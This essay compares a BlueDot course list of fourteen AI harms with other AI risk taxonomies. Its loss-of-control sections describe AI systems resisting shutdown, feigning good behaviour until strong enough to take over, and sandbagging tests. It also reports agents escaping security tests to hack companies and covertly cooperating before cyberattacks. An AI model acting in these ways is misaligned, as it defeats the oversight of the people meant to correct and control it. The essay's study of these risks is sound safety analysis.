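People disagree about what counts as losing control of AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, found that control can be recovered under some definitions, while under others the loss is practically permanent. They propose three degrees: *deviation*, which is fairly easy to contain; *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as bad as human extinction. They leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, although Jones begins with it.

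Jones's account follows *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A police force wants less crime, but it can more easily measure reported crime. An AI system that is very good at reducing reported crime might do so by suppressing complaints or hiding the force's failures. Institutions already have this problem, and AI would make it worse by trying far more strategies than people can.

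At first people would notice and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do the checking too, and the checkers would have measurable goals of their own. Close oversight costs money, and a company or country that slowed down would fall behind its competitors. Jones gives the example of Microsoft, which launched its Bing chatbot despite OpenAI's warnings about unhinged answers. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

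In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people would either use the AI that was still fairly well-behaved to repair the rest or, if they had lost the power to repair things, soon lose everything. Christiano conceded that the state might last only a short time, perhaps about a year, before AI systems took over by force. He also wrote that he thought the median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Jones mentions neither point, so a beginner could think the slow decline was more likely and would last longer than Christiano thought.

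The list uses the Post Office scandal as its example of people trusting a system they did not understand, but Jones's figures need updating. The accounting software, Horizon, reported false shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran them. Jones mentions hundreds of prosecutions and at least four suicides. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Jones also says that 236 people were in prison "for years", but at least some of them served less time. Seema Misra, for example, served about four months.

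The case shows that an institution can trust faulty software for years despite mounting evidence, and that courts may not catch the error. English law presumed that computers worked properly, which made the software hard to challenge. But Horizon was not AI, and people could still overrule it. Managers could have stopped the prosecutions at any time, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions. The scandal supports one step in Christiano's argument, the failure of oversight, but it doesn't show that a system can become too complex or too powerful for people to fix.

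### Sudden loss of control

Control could also disappear quickly if AI systems became good enough to improve themselves. Each improvement would make the next one easier, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A simple equation shows what this would take:

dC/dt = kC^r

C is AI capability, dC/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall speed, and r is how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress.

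| Value of r | Growth | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | about 41% longer than the one before |
| 1 | exponential | the same as the one before |
| 2 | faster than exponential | half as long as the one before |

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take six months and three months. If this continued, capability would become infinite after two years. Shortages of chips or electricity would slow growth before then, but perhaps not before AI had far outgrown human control. Jones writes of growth at "potentially an exponential rate", which is the middle row. Exponential growth that doubled capability once a year might leave time to respond. A sudden loss of control would require r above 1 or a very large k.

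Nobody knows the value of r for AI research, and it depends partly on how one measures capability. Better AI can do more of the research, which pushes r up. Ideas may become harder to find, and experiments need scarce computing power, both of which push r down.

AI can already do some of the work. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Those tasks were clearly defined, whereas researchers must also decide which questions are worth asking. The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast.

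Christiano's slow decline assumes that AI has spread widely through the economy. If progress were fast enough, he expected much the same problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Governments and the public would then have little chance to learn from smaller failures first.

### Active takeover

In Jones's third scenario, an AI system tries to take control from humans, which neither of the first two requires. The argument relies on *instrumental subgoals*, which are steps that help with almost any goal. For example, a system that runs a factory will usually produce more if it has more resources, and will produce nothing if someone switches it off. It could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a desire to survive. If it expected people to stop it, its best plan would be to behave well until it was strong enough to win, which Jones calls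 a *treacherous turn*.

Christiano's post bases a version of this argument on how AI systems are trained. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gets influence. If developers then give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for gaining power. Christiano also gives a reason for hope. Training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake them.

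Jones left open whether training would produce such systems, and added that a system with no plan might do similar damage by malfunctioning. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened to hurt people who criticised it, though it had no means of doing so. In the more serious Hugging Face incident, which came to light in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and hacked a startup.

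The incident proves that an agent can escape the limits its developer has set. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would seek lasting power, because an agent may break rules just to finish its current task.

Sceptics can point out that researchers often find bad behaviour by designing situations to elicit it. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate in its self-replication tests, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But it found no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously, so a model may have a dangerous ability without any tendency to use it. Companies also keep finding faults and retraining their models, a kind of gradual correction that gives Christiano some hope.

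The institute's evidence only covers models up to October 2025, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The institute also found that models could sometimes *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse in a test, when told to. It had no evidence of models doing so unprompted, but a reassuring test result would be worthless if the model had hidden its abilities. Stix and colleagues argue that even solving alignment would not remove the danger, since a system with wide access to important infrastructure could still malfunction and cause a catastrophe. They therefore recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task.

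### Unknown risks

Under the last heading, Jones reminds readers that new technologies cause harms nobody predicted. BlueDot argued in its 2023 document that if AI changes society as much as agriculture did, its effects will be even harder to foresee than those of the combustion engine. Nobody can test this heading like the others, but the list's history gives it some support, because Jones worried about companion chatbots but did not mention the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues later linked to ordinary use.

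Jones advises making institutions better at noticing new risks and responding to them. Stix and colleagues note that California requires developers of the most advanced AI by law to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Legislators can list only the kinds of incident they have thought of, so people also need somewhere to report problems that fit no category, and someone with a duty to investigate them. The Post Office received many early complaints about Horizon from the people who used it every day, but did not investigate them properly.

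## How the list compares with other classifications of AI risk

Jones mostly sorts risks by harm, while most other writers sort them by cause, so the same event can fall into different categories. A flood of forged news articles, for example, is "disinformation" on Jones's list and "malicious use" in a scheme based on causes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies in the dozens.

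### Classifications by cause

By 2019 writers on AI commonly divided its risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system fails. They added *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one disputed reading, the railways' interlocking timetables helped to spread the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

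Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by imagining one person behaving differently. If a terrorist loses access to a model, or an engineer takes more care, the risk of misuse or an accident falls a lot. A structural risk stays about the same, because someone else under the same pressure would probably make the same choice. Structural risks therefore need regulation or agreements between countries, which policymakers may neglect if they think only about misuse and accidents.

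Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four categories, each with its own remedies:

| Category | Type of cause | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | intentional | restrict access to the most dangerous models, make developers liable |
| AI race | environmental or structural | safety regulation, international coordination |
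| Organizational risks | accidental | audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | internal to the AI system | technical research on control |

Jones borrowed passages from this overview but did not use its four categories. The biggest omission is organizational risk, which has no heading in Jones's list. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this risk with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, and worry that an AI company might suppress its own staff's concerns or let a model leak.

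Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also sorts risks into four categories. *Misuse* is when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. *Misalignment* is when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A *mistake* is when the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. This last definition uses the 2019 test, and Dafoe co-authored both papers.

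Shah and colleagues group together risks that call for similar defences. They say the result "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, arguing that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from mistakes unlikely and that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address.

This is sensible for a company planning its own research, but the definitions leave out a developer that deliberately uses its own obedient AI to seize power. That would not be misuse, because the developer wanted it. Nor would it be misalignment, a mistake, or a structural risk, since a structural risk has no single agent at fault. Jones's heading on authoritarianism covers the case. Jones has since suggested that companies and governments find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the wrongdoers.

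The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is for policymakers, who have to act before the evidence is complete. It divides risks into three categories with eight subsections. *Malicious use* covers AI-generated content in crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* covers unreliable systems and loss of control. *Systemic risks* covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report groups loss of control with unreliable systems, whereas Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes because a hostile system needs different defences from a faulty one.

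The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capability, so three of Jones's headings (discrimination, privacy and copyright) now fall outside the best-known official assessment. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the broader concerns. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel arranged its first findings by area of life, with separate domains for economic implications and for human rights, information and democracy.

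### A repository that sorts both ways

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and classifies them in two ways. The *causal taxonomy* records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The *domain taxonomy* has seven areas of harm, divided into 24 subdomains.

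Some risks were too vague to sort. Of those that could be classified by cause, 42% came from AI systems and 38% from humans, while the rest were unclear or due to both. Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each, and for nearly a third, the intent was unclear in the original sources. Only 13% arose before deployment.

The repository's main purpose is to give people a common vocabulary. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should not leak its training data or that a government should not spy on its citizens. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of wide deployment, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A common vocabulary also lets people compare laws. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how researchers checked which risks more than 1,000 governance documents covered.

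The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, which is also the main weakness of Jones's flat list. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category as they would.

### The fourteen headings by cause

The table below sorts Jones's headings by the four causes used throughout this reference. The sorting is based on the examples Jones gives under each heading, and other readers might reasonably place some headings differently.

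| Heading | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual malfunctions | accident | none |
| Discrimination | accident | systemic |
| Reduced social connection | systemic | misalignment |
| Invasions of privacy | systemic | misuse, misalignment |
| Copyright infringement | systemic | misuse |
| Worker exploitation | systemic | none |
| Disinformation | misuse | none |
| Bioterrorism | misuse | none |
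| Authoritarianism, inequality and lock-in | systemic | misuse |
| War | systemic | misuse, accident |
| Gradual loss of control | misalignment | systemic |
| Sudden loss of control | misalignment | misuse |
| Active takeover | misalignment | accident |
| Unknown risks | impossible to sort | |

Nine of the fourteen headings include more than one kind of cause. Systemic causes appear under eight, more than any other kind, although no heading mentions them. Jones does not always classify the same problem in the same way. *What is AI alignment?*, written for BlueDot's alignment course, gives image generators that exaggerate stereotypes as an example of misalignment, but in an essay from January 2025 Jones counted discriminatory hiring systems as malfunctions.

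Worker exploitation and copyright are in the systemic rows mainly because they fit the other causes worse. A contractor that underpays its data labellers is clearly to blame, so the harm is hardly structural in the strict sense. But the contractor is not misusing an AI system, and no system has failed. The harm happens while people are making the system, before anyone uses it. Classifications that start from what a user or a model does tend to leave out such harms and the people who suffer them, whereas Jones's list includes these harms under two headings.

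The list also separates risks that a classification by cause would merge. Misalignment is the main cause under all three headings on loss of control, but a slow decline would give people time to notice and respond, which a sudden one might not.

### Three hard cases

In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car did not register the woman underneath it and dragged her, which in DeepMind's terms was a mistake. The company then deliberately gave the regulator a false report. The MIT repository's causal taxonomy would need separate entries for these, with the dragging as an AI system's unintentional harm and the false report as a human's intentional harm. Organizational risk, a category from Hendrycks and colleagues that Jones left out, covers both.

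Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount another crash, a fatal collision involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure, which better sensors would not have removed, to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

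The threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot are harder to place. Jones mentions them under "active takeover", though the chatbot was a fairly simple text predictor. It may have failed at being helpful, which would be a failure of competence, or it may have been able to answer politely but was trying to do something else, which would be misalignment. In the alignment article, Jones admits that the two kinds of failure are often very hard to tell apart, especially in language models.

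Whether the chatbot's threats came from incompetence or misalignment matters because the remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer threats if the cause was incompetence, but it could be worse if the cause was misalignment, since it might find a way to act on them. Microsoft's early release of the chatbot, despite OpenAI's warnings, was also a structural cause.

The last case is the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepMind's scheme would usually make it misuse, because the user is the adversary. Jones's alignment article instead divides the work of making AI go well into five problems:

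- *alignment*, getting AI systems to try to do what their creators intend
- *capabilities*, making them good at what they try to do
- *moral philosophy*, working out what people should want them to do
- *governance*, deterring harmful development and use
- *resilience*, preparing the rest of society to cope with the damage

A jailbreak fits three of these categories at once, because the model does not follow its creators' instructions, nothing deters the user, and the result is dangerous only if society is poorly prepared for it. Each category calls for a different response. The list of fourteen harms does not include jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is a step towards a harm. BlueDot Impact's text does mention, under bioterrorism, that removing the safeguards from an open model cost only $200. BlueDot's later threat pathways can include steps like these.

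In all three cases, the cause is a better guide to a remedy than the harm is, but it takes longer to establish. Explaining the Uber crash took an investigation, and the cause of the Bing threats remains ambiguous. A beginner can recognise that a car injured someone without knowing the cause, which is a good reason to begin a course with harms. Some remedies also depend only on the harm. Vaccines and early detection help against an outbreak whether a terrorist or a careless laboratory released the pathogen.

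### What the list covers

The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends the repository for developing curricula, among other uses, so comparing a course reading against it is reasonable. Jones's list touches all seven of the repository's domains, but covers some more fully than others.

| Domain | Main subject of a heading or section | Mentioned in passing | Missing |
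|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | discrimination | toxic content, unequal performance across groups | |
| Privacy and security | privacy | | attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | filter bubbles | unintended falsehoods | |
| Malicious actors and misuse | disinformation and surveillance, weapons | cyberattacks (which share a subdomain with weapons) | fraud and sexual deepfakes |
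| Human-computer interaction | reliance on chatbots, loss of human agency | | |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | concentrated power, inequality and jobs, devalued creative work | AI races, weak governance | environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | misaligned goals, unreliable systems | dangerous capabilities, opaque systems | AI welfare, conflict between AI systems |

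By this rough count, the list deals properly with 12 of the 24 subdomains, mentions another seven and omits five. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered eight on average and 20 at most, so Jones's list is broad for a short introduction. Two of the subdomains it omits are also rare in those documents, only 3% of which discussed the welfare of AI systems and 7% the risks from AI systems interacting with each other. BlueDot's 2023 document did include risks from such interactions, in its passage on failed bargaining.

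The list's limited coverage of cyberattacks is a more serious weakness. Jones mentions them only as a way for one state to disable another's nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues give them a full subsection, with strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion.

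At that point, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. The February 2026 report, however, uses only evidence published before December 2025. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, by August, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. A beginner who tried to place such an incident on Jones's list would have to choose between "individual malfunctions", which seems too mild, and "active takeover", which assumes too much about the agents' goals.

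The omission of fraud and sexual deepfakes is also surprising because they are among the easiest harms to recognise. Making harms recognisable is the advantage of sorting by harm. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In another study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues warn that good data on how often such crimes happen are still scarce, partly because victims are reluctant to report them.

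AI's environmental harm is also easy to explain to a beginner. Experts in one forecasting survey expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, in the median scenario. The damage will depend largely on how companies generate the power.

### Jones's second thoughts

In the January 2025 essay, Jones criticised the habit of dividing AI risk into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. Jones argued that three problems would remain even if alignment were solved, whereas people who divide risk this way may think that solving it would remove most of the danger.

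The first is coordination. Developers who fear losing a race may rush, so even a working method of alignment might not get used properly. If they do use it, whoever controls the most advanced AI could still gain lasting military, economic and political dominance, because such systems might replace human workers instead of making them more productive. Even if the winner doesn't want to dominate anyone, people whose work nobody needs would have little bargaining power, so Jones doubted that a universal basic income would last. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often have poor institutions for a similar reason. A national basic income would also do nothing for people in countries without AI companies.

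Jones said these worries were not new, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made the general point about structure six years earlier. Jones also acknowledged that the problems might count as misuse, but thought people who used that label tended to overlook them. This criticism applies less to the list of harms than to the three-way split, because the list has a heading for concentrated power, which includes the loss of jobs, and mentions racing under the heading of gradual loss of control.

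One commenter replied that alignment would solve more problems than Jones said it would. The commenter argued that developers would have every reason to use a working alignment method, because they would otherwise die along with everyone else. The commenter added that if AI systems shared human values, people would not need economic power, because the systems would use the world's resources for everyone's benefit.

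Jones answered that this relied on a broader meaning of alignment, in which AI acts in humanity's best interests. Solving alignment in that sense might well solve the problems of power and economics too, but it combines several hard problems into one. Jones meant only that a system tries to do what its creators intend. Such a system could help its developer survive and prosper while being bad for everyone else.

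The commenter accepted the distinction and argued more narrowly that if AI obeys its creators, the economic problem becomes the problem of power, because the outcome depends on whether the people in control choose to share. The commenter also thought that one winner might be safer than many owners of powerful AI, any of whom could want revenge. Jones agreed that giving such AI to several powerful adversaries was a bad plan, but argued that people could still act now to make a well-meaning winner more likely.

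Another commenter objected that the term "power distribution" presupposes a solution. The aim could instead be to stop anyone from seizing control and to settle conflicting interests fairly, and spreading power widely is only one way to try to do that.

The reduction to a single question, who controls aligned AI, seems right for the economy but works less well for coordination. Developers race before anyone has won, and a company can cut corners because it underestimates the danger, even if a failure would kill its own staff. Coordination is also the problem that lost its heading when Jones revised the list.
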